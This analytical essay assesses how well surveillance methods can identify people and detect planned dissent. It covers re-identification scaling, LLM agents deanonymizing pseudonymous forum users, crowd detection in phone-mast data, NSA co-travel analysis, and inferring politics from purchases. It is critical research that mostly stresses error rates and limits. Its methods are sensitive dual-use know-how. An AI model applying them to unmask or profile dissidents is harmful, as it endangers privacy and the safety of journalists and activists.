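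How fast correctness falls therefore depends on how many new patterns appear as more people join. The model describes this with two numbers, entropy and tail complexity. Entropy measures the average information in the records in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Tail complexity measures how far the population extends into rare patterns. Correctness falls slowly when tail complexity is high, because newcomers keep bringing patterns that nobody else has, but it can collapse when tail complexity is low and newcomers mostly repeat existing patterns.

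In one example, a method correctly identifies 99 per cent of people in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000. The model forecasts 21 per cent for a group of 10,000, far below the 61 per cent or so expected if accuracy fell by 19 points with each tenfold increase. The method distinguishes 99 patterns in the first group and 800 in the second, but only about 2,100 in the third, because it is running out of ways to tell people apart.

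Entropy alone can be a misleading measure of how easily people can be identified. The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion, holds only if every pattern is equally common. With 40 bits, the model gives a correctness of 99 per cent for the world's population at a tail complexity of 0, but only 45 per cent at a tail complexity of 1, because many people share the common patterns.

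Rocher and colleagues applied the model to published tests of four techniques:

| What identifies the person | Size of the test | Tail complexity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph of the face | 1 million faces | 1.0 | 62% correct among 7.53 billion people |
| Technical settings of a web browser | 5.5 million browsers | 0.68 | 75% correct among 4 billion devices |
| Direct phone contacts | 43,000 phones | 0.43 | Falls fast above 100 to 1,000 people |
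| Writing style | 500 authors | 0.33 | Falls fast above 100 to 1,000 people |

Face recognition, contact patterns and writing style are about equally good at picking out one person among 100. In a city, only face recognition would still be useful for picking out most people. A small trial of contact matching or style matching can therefore look as impressive as one of face recognition, but it is weak evidence of how the method would work on a population.

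These forecasts are rough. When the researchers predicted results for groups ten times larger than the ones they tested, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching of demographic details and 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition. For groups a hundred times larger, the machine-learning error rose to 18 points. Forecasting writing-style results from 500 authors to a whole country is a much larger extrapolation.

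### Language models and pseudonymous writing

A year after that forecast, Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the owners of pseudonymous online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

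A second experiment measured the effect of scale. The software started with a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's account in a pool of Hacker News users. It summarised what each account revealed about its owner, shortlisted similar ones, compared the candidates in detail, and gave no answer when it wasn't confident enough. Precision stayed at 90 per cent throughout. Recall was 68 per cent in a pool of 1,000 and 55 per cent in a pool of 89,000. Extending that trend to a million accounts gives about 45 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. The same kind of extrapolation gives about 35 per cent for that test.

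The software relies mainly on what people reveal about their lives. In another test, the researchers reduced Reddit accounts to film reviews, which made them more like purchase records. Recall at 90 per cent precision fell to 8.5 per cent among 9,781 users. It was 3 per cent for people who mentioned only one film in both halves of the data and 48 per cent for those who mentioned ten or more.

All these tests assumed that the person was in the pool, but an investigator with a list of hostile accounts could not be sure of that. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, recall would still be about 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision.

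The test was too small to support that calculation. Among ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match and the software would find 90 of them. To keep precision at 90 per cent, it could give wrong names to only ten of the other 9,999,000, or about one in a million. The test included about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure an error rate that low. Even if the software made no mistakes on them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 5,000. At that rate, the software would produce about 6,000 wrong names along with the 90 right ones.

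The test profiles were also unusually easy to identify, because people who link their account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide and probably write more freely about their jobs and schools than people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may be lower for real pseudonymous accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar. For ethical reasons, they did not try to identify anyone on either forum who was actually anonymous.

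Other researchers have since tried harder cases, many of them using 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues later appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists, based on checking the matches by hand. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found only 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that held up when they repeated the search. Even those are uncertain, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who took part.

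To get firm answers, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models named 47 to 48 per cent of these people. This is far higher than the 3.4 per cent mostly because everyone in the artificial set had a public web page and many were journalists, film-makers or business founders. Within that set, the models on average confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors, because professors have research topics and publications that point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as an estimate for the general population.

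They also found that three of the models could name 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees without searching, using only what the models had learned in training. When a search had turned up the right person but the model answered wrongly, it named a specific innocent person in 82 per cent of cases.

Ko and colleagues also had mixed results with older, more ordinary material. An AI agent named ten people from 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006, but the researchers had picked those histories from about 1.6 million because the same places, jobs or interests recurred in them. The agent identified one person from 30 chatbot conversations, in a group of no more than twelve possible users.

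Rocher and colleagues forecast in 2025 that finding the author of a comment among all of a country's internet users might work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. Their forecast was about writing style, while the new methods use the content of what people write, which contains much more information. At 89,000 accounts, language models did far better than the curve for style would have predicted, at least with users who were not trying to hide their identity. The forecast may well still be right about style, but it is no longer a good guide to how safe a pseudonym is.

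The figures for a million accounts are less reliable. Lermen and colleagues obtained them by assuming that recall falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the pool. The same assumption gave 61 per cent instead of 21 in the earlier example, and Rocher and colleagues found that such curves can be badly wrong in either direction. The two studies also measure different things, because Lermen and colleagues allowed the language models to give no answer, while the scaling law assumes a guess for everyone.

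### From a unique record to a name, and from a name to an opinion

A unique record stays anonymous until someone links it to information from elsewhere. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes a study that could identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users from their two most-used masts if their home and work addresses were available. Without the addresses, the same two masts could single out a record but not reveal whose it was. The four points in the phone studies must also come from an outside source, such as a post with a location attached or a person who watched the target make a call.

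How hard it is to identify someone depends on who is looking. A company that buys location data by advertising identifier has to work out the owner's name from where the phone spends the night. A government that can order the operator to hand over its customer register often doesn't need to do this, because the operator already knows whose phone it is. Re-identification research is therefore most relevant to agencies and private buyers who hold coded records and can't easily get the register. Even if re-identification methods work poorly, that does little to protect people from a state with full access.

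Attaching a name to a record also exposes everything else in it. Rocher and colleagues recount that in 2016 journalists identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of three million Germans and learned about their medical conditions and sexual preferences. Similarly, a pseudonymous account that criticises the government already contains its owner's dissent, so the police may need only a name. Lermen and colleagues list the surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the likely uses of their method.

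The eight people above the bakery have not written anything like that. Someone with their phone mast records, card payments and app locations could probably identify them, but could not tell from their names that they were planning a campaign.

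## Finding protests and gatherings in phone data

An authority that doesn't know whom to look for could look for gatherings instead, by watching for phone masts that suddenly serve far more phones than usual. Researchers have searched phone records for crowds in Rwanda, Côte d'Ivoire, France and Hungary, mostly to help with emergencies or city planning.

### How a count becomes an alarm

The usual technique is anomaly detection. Software calculates the average number of phones in each cell (the area that one antenna covers) for each hour of the week, and the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of counts around that average. It raises an alarm when a new count is too many standard deviations from the average.

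Suppose a city-centre cell normally shows 5,000 of one operator's phones at seven on a Thursday evening, with a standard deviation of 300. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal goes off at 5,900 phones. If the operator has 40 per cent of the market and everyone carries one phone, the 900 extra phones mean about 2,250 extra people. A meeting of 15 would add about six of the operator's phones, or one-fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is probably less than the change caused by a shower of rain.

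A lower threshold would give the operator too many false alarms. If counts follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average by chance. A network of 10,000 cells checked every hour produces 240,000 readings a day, and therefore about 324 false alarms. To cut that to one a day, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 4.5 standard deviations, and it would then take about 3,400 extra people to trigger an alarm.

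Real counts produce more extreme readings than a normal distribution predicts. *Early Detection of Critical Urban Events using Mobile Phone Network Data* (Lemaire, Furno and colleagues, 2024) used a cut-off that 1 per cent of readings should exceed under a normal distribution, but about 3 per cent did. If readings above three standard deviations were also about three times as common as predicted, the 324 alarms would become nearly 1,000. *Analyzing the Behavior of Soccer Fans from a Mobile Phone Network Perspective* (Pintér and Felde, 2021), a study of Budapest, treated anything within five standard deviations as average. Under a normal distribution, about one reading in 3.5 million would be above that level.

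Better software could help by predicting ordinary traffic more accurately. Much of the standard deviation of 300 presumably comes from things that move many people at once, such as weather, school holidays and late trains, and a good model could allow for them. But the random coming and going of individual phones, which hid the bakery meeting, would still leave a standard deviation of about 71. Three standard deviations would then be about 212 phones, or 530 people. Adding the other operators' counts would reduce that to about 335 people. So even a far more capable model, given the same counts, could not detect a meeting of 15 in a busy cell. The meeting would stand out only where there were very few other phones.

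### Searching for events that nobody has announced

The study by Lemaire and colleagues is the largest of these tests. Orange France supplied data on about 27 million daily subscribers from March to June 2019, and the researchers tested their methods on the city of Paris. They counted the calls and text messages that each antenna handled each minute, rather than the phones present. Their better method treated the median count for the same minute of the same weekday in other weeks as normal, then estimated how unlikely each departure from it was.

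To check the alarms, the researchers compiled a list of 86 events from news reports and other sources. It consisted of 38 concerts, 24 sports events, 20 cultural events, three fires and a single demonstration. They tried three thresholds, each defined by how often an antenna would normally exceed it.

| Expected alarms per antenna in normal conditions | Precision, minute by minute | Listed events caught |
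|---|---|---|
| One every four hours | 2.4% | 69 of 86 |
| One a day | 9.3% | 38 of 86 |
| One a week | 28.6% | 31 of 86 |

Some of the 69 events detected at the loosest setting may have been matched by chance, because one alarm near an event while it was going on counted as a success. Each antenna raises an alarm about every four hours at that setting, so a three-hour concert with several antennas nearby could easily coincide with one. The weekly setting is a fairer test. It detected 36 per cent of the events, with a precision more than 100 times better than random alarms would achieve. That precision is probably an underestimate, because the list of events was incomplete and some of the "false" alarms must have come from real crowds that were not on it. The method worked best on large gatherings and missed some fires and car accidents with few witnesses.

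The demonstration was the trade unions' march on 1 May 2019, which yellow-vest protesters and black-clad militants also joined. Alarms went off at successive antennas along the route, and the strongest were near the most serious clashes. One alarm began at 17:42 close to a fire that the newspaper *Le Monde* reported at 18:21. A police commander might well find such a map useful during a march, but it provides little evidence of whether the method could discover a protest, since the unions had announced this one and the police were there in force.

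In *Inferring Unusual Crowd Events From Mobile Phone Call Detail Records*, Dong, Pinelli and colleagues (2015) studied Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire. They found no clear peak in total calls on the day of the parliamentary election in December 2011 or on the anniversary of the death of the country's first president. Traffic at the five antennas involved on election day also looked ordinary. They therefore checked whether the people in a place were somewhere unusual for them, instead of whether the place was unusually busy.

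Their software first looked for groups of at least 20 people using the same mast at about the same time. It then checked whether enough of them stayed together over several hours as they moved between masts. Finally, it compared each member's movements with that person's history to discard commuters and others following their routine. Because most people make calls only occasionally, the software had to use the movements of group members who made calls to estimate where the others had gone.

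Over 140 days, this method flagged 340 events and matched 23 of the 25 on an independent list, for a recall of 92 per cent and a precision of 6.8 per cent. A rival method designed for GPS tracks flagged 3,326 events and matched only 19. Dong and colleagues attribute the low precision to gaps in the list, which is reasonable. But the high recall is also hard to interpret. The method flagged more than two events a day on average, so if these had fallen at random, about nine days in ten would have had at least one. The published comparison lists events by date, so random flags would also have matched most of the listed events, though fewer if the flags were clustered in time.

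The list is also a poor test of whether a method can detect dissent, because none of its entries is a protest. They include Christmas, several football matches, a visit by Hillary Clinton, a fashion festival and one event labelled only "Violence".

The Abidjan approach would not find the eight people above the bakery, although it is closer to what that search would need than simple counting is, because it uses each person's habits. The records covered a random sample of 50,000 users in a country of some 20 million people, so a group of 20 in the sample represented a crowd of thousands. In a complete set of records, almost any city mast would have 20 phones on it at any hour, so the threshold would have to rise. The method also requires a crowd to move between masts, so it would miss a meeting that stays in one flat.

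### When a protest makes the phones go quiet

Both methods assume that an event brings people together. Dobra, Williams and Eagle (2014), in *Spatiotemporal Detection of Unusual Human Population Behavior Using Mobile Phone Data*, also looked for events that do the opposite. They had records from a major Rwandan operator for June 2005 to January 2009, and divided the country into five-kilometre squares, 155 of which contained masts. For each square and day, they measured how many calls people made and how often they moved between squares, then compared the results with those from the surrounding weeks. When neighbouring squares changed in the same way on the same day, the researchers treated them as one disturbance.

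Drops in activity were more common than rises and matched violence and protests better. The rises mostly matched happy occasions such as Christmas and New Year, although a series of earthquakes in 2008 also made people call and travel more. In November 2006, 15,000 people demonstrated in Kigali, the capital, and the next day movement fell in 13 neighbouring squares in and around the city. Two years later, tens of thousands protested against the arrest in Germany of Rose Kabuye, a prominent Rwandan official, and calls and movement fell in 45 squares the same day.

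Dobra and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed at home after the 2006 protest because they feared reprisals. If so, the software detected the people who stayed at home rather than the demonstrators. The explanation is doubtful, though, because both protests supported Rwanda's leaders against foreign governments, France in 2006 and Germany in 2008. The protests are therefore also weak evidence that the method would detect opposition to the state that holds the records.

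The matches are also uncertain. The researchers took the largest disturbances and searched news reports and a database of conflicts for events that might explain them, sometimes accepting an event from the day before. A long enough list of events will include a plausible cause for almost any date. They linked a fall in calls in 16 squares in January 2006 to an attack by four armed men on a newspaper editor's home, which seems a small event to have reduced calls in so many places. They found no cause for the drop on 24 and 25 April 2008, which covered almost the whole country. They did not calculate precision or recall, so their study shows that some protests coincide with unusually low phone use, but not how often.

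An alarm that responds only to rises would have missed both protests. Responding to falls as well doubles the number of chance alarms at the same threshold, from 324 to 648 a day in the example above.

### Measuring a known protest

A protest is much easier to study in phone data when its place and time are already known. Analysts don't have to search 240,000 readings a day, and they can use the records to estimate how many people came, when they arrived and where they live. Most research on protests and phone data takes this approach, and police forces have used location data in a similar way after demonstrations.

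*Using Location Data From Mobile Phones to Study Participation in Mass Protests* (Rotman and Shalev, 2022) examines six weeks of mass protest in Israel in 2011. Rotman and Shalev argue that location data give better estimates of the size and make-up of large demonstrations than other methods. The data also show when and where people from different social and political groups join a campaign, and which groups join together. Surveys and police estimates rarely provide that much detail over several weeks.

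In *Modelling the distance impedance of protest attendance*, Traag, Quax and Sloot (2016) studied how far people travel to protest. They took 39 protests from a public database of political conflict, all in one African country that they left unnamed to prevent misuse. They counted someone as a participant if that person made far more calls than usual from the mast nearest the protest that day. This gave an average of about 340 participants per protest. Most came from nearby, and attendance fell to roughly a third with each doubling of distance.

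Traag and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is weak. It excludes protesters who didn't use their phones or who live or work near the site, and it includes spectators. The database gave only the date of each protest, so a person who made calls at the site in the morning could count as having joined a march in the afternoon. The researchers warn that they may have measured unusual presence rather than protest, and they recommend comparing protests with other kinds of event.

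A much larger test used the Women's March of 21 January 2017, when about 4.8 million people took part in more than 900 protests across the United States. For *News and Geolocated Social Media Accurately Measure Protest Size Variation*, Sobolev, Chen and colleagues (2020) obtained app location data on just over 10 million people from a data broker. They looked only at cities where a public database had recorded a protest, and removed anyone travelling in a vehicle. They divided each city into squares of about 150 metres, picked out the most crowded 1 per cent, and counted everyone in them as a protester.

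The resulting figures varied from city to city in much the same way as newspaper estimates. That is useful to researchers, who otherwise rely on numbers from organisers and police. According to a study that Sobolev and colleagues cite, those two agree only about 22 per cent of the time. The crowded squares were also close to the places that organisers had announced. But the true attendance is unknown, and the phone data covered only a fraction of it. The data showed an average of 238 people per city, compared with more than 10,000 in news reports.

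This rule cannot discover a protest, because every city has a most crowded 1 per cent of squares every day. On an ordinary Saturday, it would pick out places like shopping streets and stations and count everyone on foot there as a protester. Sobolev and colleagues acknowledge that even on the day of the march, some of the people they counted were probably vendors, police officers or curious passers-by.

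The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also had a known place and time. *Profiling Insurrection* (Van Dijcke and Wright, 2021) used location data from more than 40 million devices to estimate how many people from each community had attended the "March to Save America" that day, and combined these estimates with data on how each community had voted. A later version, *Isolation and Insurrection* (Sonin, Van Dijcke and Wright), reports findings about communities rather than individual phone owners. It found that partisanship had a stronger effect on participation in politically isolated communities, and that more people came from states that Donald Trump had narrowly lost.

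### What a 94 per cent accurate classifier had to distinguish

*Machine Learning Methods of Protest Detection* (Sobolev, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a classifier that identified participants in the Women's March with 94 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent precision. This looks like evidence that software can recognise individual protesters.

People who march together should follow similar paths, so the shape of a person's path is a sensible way to identify protesters. Counting everyone near a march would include many bystanders, and in Washington tens of thousands of tourists may visit the National Mall in a day. Sobolev recorded each phone's position every 15 minutes for two hours and measured it from the phone's own starting point, so the data showed the shape of the path but not where in the city it was. He used a convolutional neural network,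 a kind of model best known for recognising images, because it can detect a short pattern wherever it occurs. It should therefore detect someone who joined the march late or halfway along the route.

Nobody had asked the phones' owners what they were doing, so Sobolev used their locations to label protesters and non-protesters for training and testing the network. He counted people as protesters if they were in the most crowded 1 per cent of squares when the protest began, and as non-protesters if they were at least a mile and a half away. He excluded everyone else from both training and testing.

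The 94 per cent accuracy figure therefore measures how well the network distinguishes people deep inside a crowd from people in another part of town. The network was built for the harder cases, the tourists, shoppers and latecomers near the march, but they had no labels, so its accuracy on them could not be measured. Sobolev still used the network to sort them, then compared the total for each protest with news estimates. The totals accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in those estimates. This suggests that the totals partly reflect the size of the protests, but it doesn't show that the network classified individuals correctly.

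Gaps in the records may also have made the network more accurate. About 20 per cent of positions were missing, mostly among the non-protesters, and Sobolev filled them in by drawing straight lines between known points. Accuracy rose from 86 to 94 per cent when he added an input marking the filled-in positions, which he intended to make the network rely less on them. But the marks also gave information about the label, since a path with many gaps was more likely to belong to a non-protester.

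Sobolev and his co-authors tried something similar in their 2020 study of the march, adding a step based on the paths people walked. They dropped it after the data provider raised concerns, and noted that early results suggested it made the estimates worse. They do not say whether they used the network from the thesis. The thesis is poor support for the capability view because Sobolev trained the network separately for each protest. Someone has to supply a protest to train it on before it can be used.

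### Telling a protest from a concert

An alarm shows only that something unusual has happened, and the pattern of phone use gives limited clues about what it was. Timing helps to identify emergencies. Lemaire and colleagues describe earlier research which found that calls jump immediately after a bombing or an accident and then start to fall, but build up gradually around a festival. A planned protest also builds up gradually, so its timing resembles a festival's.

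Movement is a better clue because a march, unlike a concert, doesn't stay in one place. But many other events also move through a city, so Lemaire and colleagues put demonstrations in the same category as running and cycling races. The only events on their Paris list that covered several locations were the May Day march and the Paris Marathon.

A drop in activity is just as ambiguous. In Rwanda, phone activity fell around protests, but also on the anniversary of the start of the 1994 genocide, when the country mourns. Pintér and Felde studied records from about two million SIM cards during the 2016 European Championship, when Hungary played its matches in France. Activity in Budapest fell below average while Hungary was playing Portugal, jumped when Hungary scored, and hardly changed when Portugal did. Afterwards, thousands of fans filled the city's main boulevard and disrupted public transport.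 The researchers describe this celebration as "comparable to mass protests from a data perspective".

People usually resolve the ambiguity with information from elsewhere. A list of sports fixtures and concerts explains many alarms, and a camera or an officer on the spot can explain most of the rest. Lemaire and colleagues intend their system as an early warning to be used alongside cameras and reports from the scene. Photographs posted online can serve the same purpose. Sobolev describes a 2017 system by Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo that learned from hand-labelled pictures to distinguish protests from concerts and sports events. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to images of protests than to text and location data, although neural networks can now classify such images. Schneier reported that AI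 can already answer plain-language questions about video, so newer models probably add most by interpreting images, for example by reading the banners on a street where phone counts show a crowd.

An analyst with pseudonymous records instead of counts can also check whether the same phones were at earlier rallies. This might well distinguish a protest from a concert, but the analyst has to know about the earlier rallies, and the method begins to sort people by their politics.

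### Warning before a crowd forms

Phone counts change only once people have begun to gather. Public posts could in principle give earlier warning, because organisers who want a large crowd have to tell people where and when to come. Searches for the time or route of a march might do the same. *Detecting Mass Protest through Social Media* cites EMBERS, an early system that used openly available sources to forecast civil unrest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented it in 2014 in *"Beating the news" with EMBERS*.

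Such forecasts are easy to overrate. In a capital with a demonstration every weekend, a rule that always predicts one for Saturday will nearly always be right. A forecasting system is useful only if it beats that rule, for example by predicting the first protest in a quiet town, and does so early enough for someone to act.

Finding the relevant posts is also difficult. Sobolev's thesis describes work by Zhang and Pan (2019) on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, where fewer than one in 10,000 sampled posts concerned a street protest. To get enough examples, they first selected posts containing words from an expert-written list, then trained neural networks on the text and pictures of almost 10 million posts. Their software separates posts about real protests from posts that only discuss the same grievances. It detects protests that people are already writing about and does not predict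 future ones.

Public posts, on the other hand, can be as good as location data for measuring a protest. Sobolev and colleagues counted the Twitter accounts in each city that used one of three phrases connected with the Women's March. The count was within half a standard deviation of the phone estimate in 54 per cent of cities, compared with 52 per cent for news reports. A government that wanted to know which towns had protested most would have learned almost as much from the posts as from the phones of 10 million people.

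Large protests are visible in several kinds of data because their organisers want people to notice them. The eight people above the bakery don't want to be noticed, so anyone searching for them would have to look for ties between particular phones.

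## Inferring private ties and political views from behaviour

A search for the eight people above the bakery would have to infer that they know one another and that they oppose the government, both of which they keep private. Researchers usually study these two kinds of inference separately. Some use meetings and calls to infer friendships, while others use purchases, browsing or writing to infer how people vote.

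### Ties from shared places and times

In 2009, Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer published the best-known test of whether phone data can reveal friendships, *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data*. They gave phones to 94 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and for nine months recorded which other phones each one came near and which it called. They also asked the participants who their friends were. Using the phone data alone, they identified 95 per cent of the friendships. Time together in the evenings, at weekends and away from campus was much stronger evidence of friendship than time together at work, since colleagues share a building whether or not they are friends.

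The phones in that study detected one another by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link that shows who is near whom far more precisely than phone mast records do. The study also covered only 94 people, who form 4,371 possible pairs. A city of a million has about 500 billion, so an error rate too low to notice at the university could produce a vast number of falsely inferred friendships in the city.

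In 2010, David Crandall and colleagues used much sparser records, the times and places of photographs on the website Flickr. *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010), a Cornell University press release, puts the sample at 38 million photographs from about half a million people. The researchers divided the world into squares of one degree, roughly 80 kilometres across at middle latitudes. They counted how often two people had taken photographs in the same square on the same day, then checked whether the two were contacts on Flickr. Knight reports in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* that pairs with three such coincidences had a 5 per cent chance of being contacts, more than 300 times the 0.0134 per cent chance for a random pair. With five coincidences, the chance was nearly 60 per cent.

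On these figures, each coincidence multiplies the odds of a tie by roughly five to seven. Crandall and colleagues used a simple model to explain such steep rises. If friends spend one day in 20 together and otherwise choose independently among 100 places, they will be in the same place on about 6 per cent of days, compared with 1 per cent for strangers. Each coincidence then makes the odds of friendship about six times higher. Five coincidences multiply the odds by nearly 8,000, which raises a starting chance of one in 7,500 to roughly even.

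The researchers took care to rule out other explanations. For example, people might become contacts because they had photographed the same landmark, so the researchers compared photographs taken after a certain date only with ties that existed before it. But Flickr contacts are an imperfect measure of friendship, and many users keep their lists private. Photographs are also rarer and more deliberate than most behavioural traces. Phones connect to masts all day, so two strangers in the same city would share an 80-kilometre square every day. The method therefore needs much smaller areas and shorter periods when it is used with phone data.

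### The NSA's CO-TRAVELER programme

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has applied the same idea to phones around the world. In the *Washington Post* article *NSA Tracking Cellphone Locations Worldwide, Snowden Documents Show*, Gellman and Soltani (2013) reported that the agency was gathering nearly 5 billion phone location records a day, covering at least hundreds of millions of devices. They drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A set of tools called CO-TRAVELER searched the records for phones whose movements overlapped. The main aim was to find unknown associates of people the agency was already tracking, which is a look-up rather than a pattern search.

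The tools could apparently do pattern searches too. Gellman and Soltani write that the tools did not require knowing or even suspecting a target in advance. A follow-up article, *New Documents Show How the NSA Infers Relationships* (Soltani and Gellman, 2013), describes the agency examining the movements of potentially everyone to flag new surveillance targets.

The NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics*, a 24-page overview that the agency wrote in October 2012 and the *Washington Post* published in 2013, describes a tool meant to discover whether anyone was following American intelligence officers abroad. The tool compared an officer's path with those of other phones in the same city. This should be one of the easier tasks for such software, because the agency knows exactly where its officer went and few strangers would follow the same winding route. Even so, the agency wrote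 that "results have not been validated by operational analysts".

CO-TRAVELER is strong evidence that a state can collect enough location data to look for ties among strangers worldwide. The reporting gives no figures for how many of the ties CO-TRAVELER found were real, or how many real ones it missed.

### How often strangers meet by luck

Chance meetings are more common than most people expect, because a city contains so many pairs of people. Suppose a million people each visit a random place in each of 100 time slots, choosing from 10,000 places. Any given pair has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting in each slot, so most pairs never meet. The chance that a pair meets at least three times is about one in 6 million. But there are 500 billion pairs, so about 80,000 of them will meet three or more times by chance.

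Real people don't spread out so evenly. Suppose the same city consists of ten districts, each with 100,000 people and 1,000 places, and nobody leaves their own district. Each place is as crowded as before, but the number of chance meetings rises sharply.

| Meetings between a pair | Pairs, if people roam the whole city | Pairs, if people stay in their district |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 24.6 million | 232 million |
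| At least 3 | 80,000 | 7.5 million |
| At least 4 | 195 | 182,000 |
| At least 5 | Fewer than 1 | 3,500 |

Only a tenth as many pairs can now meet, but each pair is more than 900 times as likely to meet three times. Shared timetables have a similar effect. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* describes a study of 20 million bus trips in Singapore, which found that strangers regularly encountered one another and that these encounters linked people across the whole city. Requiring more meetings would quickly eliminate pairs who had met by chance, but two commuters who take the 7:40 bus every morning would pass almost any threshold.

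The place and time of a meeting help to distinguish friends from strangers who happen to be nearby. Ten thousand people in a railway station form about 50 million pairs, hardly any of whom have come to meet each other, whereas eight people in a flat probably all have. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* cites a comparison with Facebook friendships which found that meetings in places with a wide mix of visitors were weaker evidence of a tie than meetings in places that few people visit. A meeting at three in the morning is also stronger evidence, because fewer people are out then.

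The flat above the bakery is therefore a good place to find ties, provided that the records can distinguish it from the shop below and the flats next door. Someone with precise locations for all eight phones over several months could probably establish that their owners know one another. But if each person in the city has 50 friends and acquaintances, there are 25 million real ties, and only 28 of them are between these eight people.

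### Whether behaviour reveals more than a person's background

To pick the eight out from other groups of friends, the software would also have to infer their politics. A fair test would compare its accuracy with that of a clerk guessing from a person's age, address and ethnicity. *Division Does Not Imply Predictability* (Kim and Zilinsky, 2022) found that models trained only on demographic details from American surveys correctly predicted just 63.9 per cent of votes between the two main parties, when a coin toss would get about half right.

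Research on income shows how to test whether behavioural data improve on predictions from demographic details. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook posts and "likes", the pages and topics they had publicly endorsed. Adding these data to a prediction from demographic details explained a further 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in income.

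The best-known study of political views, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), made no such comparison. It used Facebook likes from 58,466 American volunteers, reducing 55,814 different likes to 100 underlying patterns from which it predicted each person's traits. Of these volunteers, 9,752 had stated their political views on their profiles. The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with a score of 85 per cent.

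The 85 per cent figure is the chance that, given one Democrat and one Republican, the model ranks the two correctly. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve, or AUC. Many readers have mistaken it for the share of people the model classified correctly, but ranking a pair is easier than classifying people one at a time. If the parties are equal in size and the scores within each follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means classifying about 77 per cent of people correctly. That is still well above Kim and Zilinsky's 63.9 per cent, but the two studies covered different people.

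Some of the model's success may also come from likes that indicate people's backgrounds. From the same likes, it distinguished black from white Americans with an AUC of 0.95 and men from women with 0.93, and it predicted age well. People who liked the Hello Kitty brand, for example, were more likely to be Democrats, but they were also more likely to be African American and were slightly younger than average. Some likes, such as those for Barack Obama, were openly political.

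Purchases provide the best evidence that behaviour can reveal more than background. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used records from a payment card company that covers about a fifth of American consumption. They identified more than 30 million cardholders who had donated to causes on either side of disputes such as gun control and gay rights. They grouped the causes into two camps and trained a model to predict a donor's camp from whether the donor had ever bought anything from each of 1,000 merchants. They excluded the donations used to assign donors to camps, then tested the model on donors who were not in the training data.

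| Information given to the model | Share of donors classified correctly, averaged over the two camps | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 81.7% | 0.904 |
| Demographics and voting in the home county | 66.0% | 0.722 |
| Personal details from credit reports | 52.5% | 0.546 |
| All three | 82.4% | 0.910 |

Purchases predicted which camp a donor supported clearly better than the donor's county did, although a guess based on the donor's precise address and own ethnicity would have been more accurate than one based on county. Part of the advantage came from political acts, since the most useful predictors included media subscriptions and donations to other organisations with known views. The donors were also unusually easy to classify, because they cared enough to give money and Conway and Boxell excluded the 0.7 per cent who had given to both camps.

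The model seems to work to some extent on people who had not donated. Conway and Boxell ranked them by predicted views, divided them into tenths, and tracked their spending after a company took a controversial stance. For a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about, the tenth most likely to agree increased their spending at the company by about 9 per cent in the following month, relative to their spending elsewhere. The tenth most likely to disagree cut theirs by about 6 per cent, and the groups in between followed in the predicted order. So the purchases of people who had not donated contain political information. But these are averages over millions of people, and the model could produce them while misclassifying many individuals.

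Other records have given weaker results. *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data* (2023) examined public posts on Venmo, an app people use to pay one another. It had limited success inferring political affiliation, with results similar to the 0.68 that an earlier study achieved for ordinary Twitter users. The researchers attributed this partly to how rarely people mention politics when they pay a friend. They compared their results with studies of Twitter, so it is unclear whether the payments add anything to a guess based on age or address.

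Bach, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting voting behavior using digital trace data*, came closest to testing ordinary citizens. About 2,000 German internet users let the researchers monitor their web browsing and phone use for four months around the 2017 federal election, and reported their votes in surveys. The records did not predict their votes well, even before subtracting what demographics alone could have predicted. Germany has several large parties, which makes votes harder to predict than if there were only two. The records also covered a much shorter period than Conway and Boxell's, and most voters are presumably less committed than people who donate to a cause.

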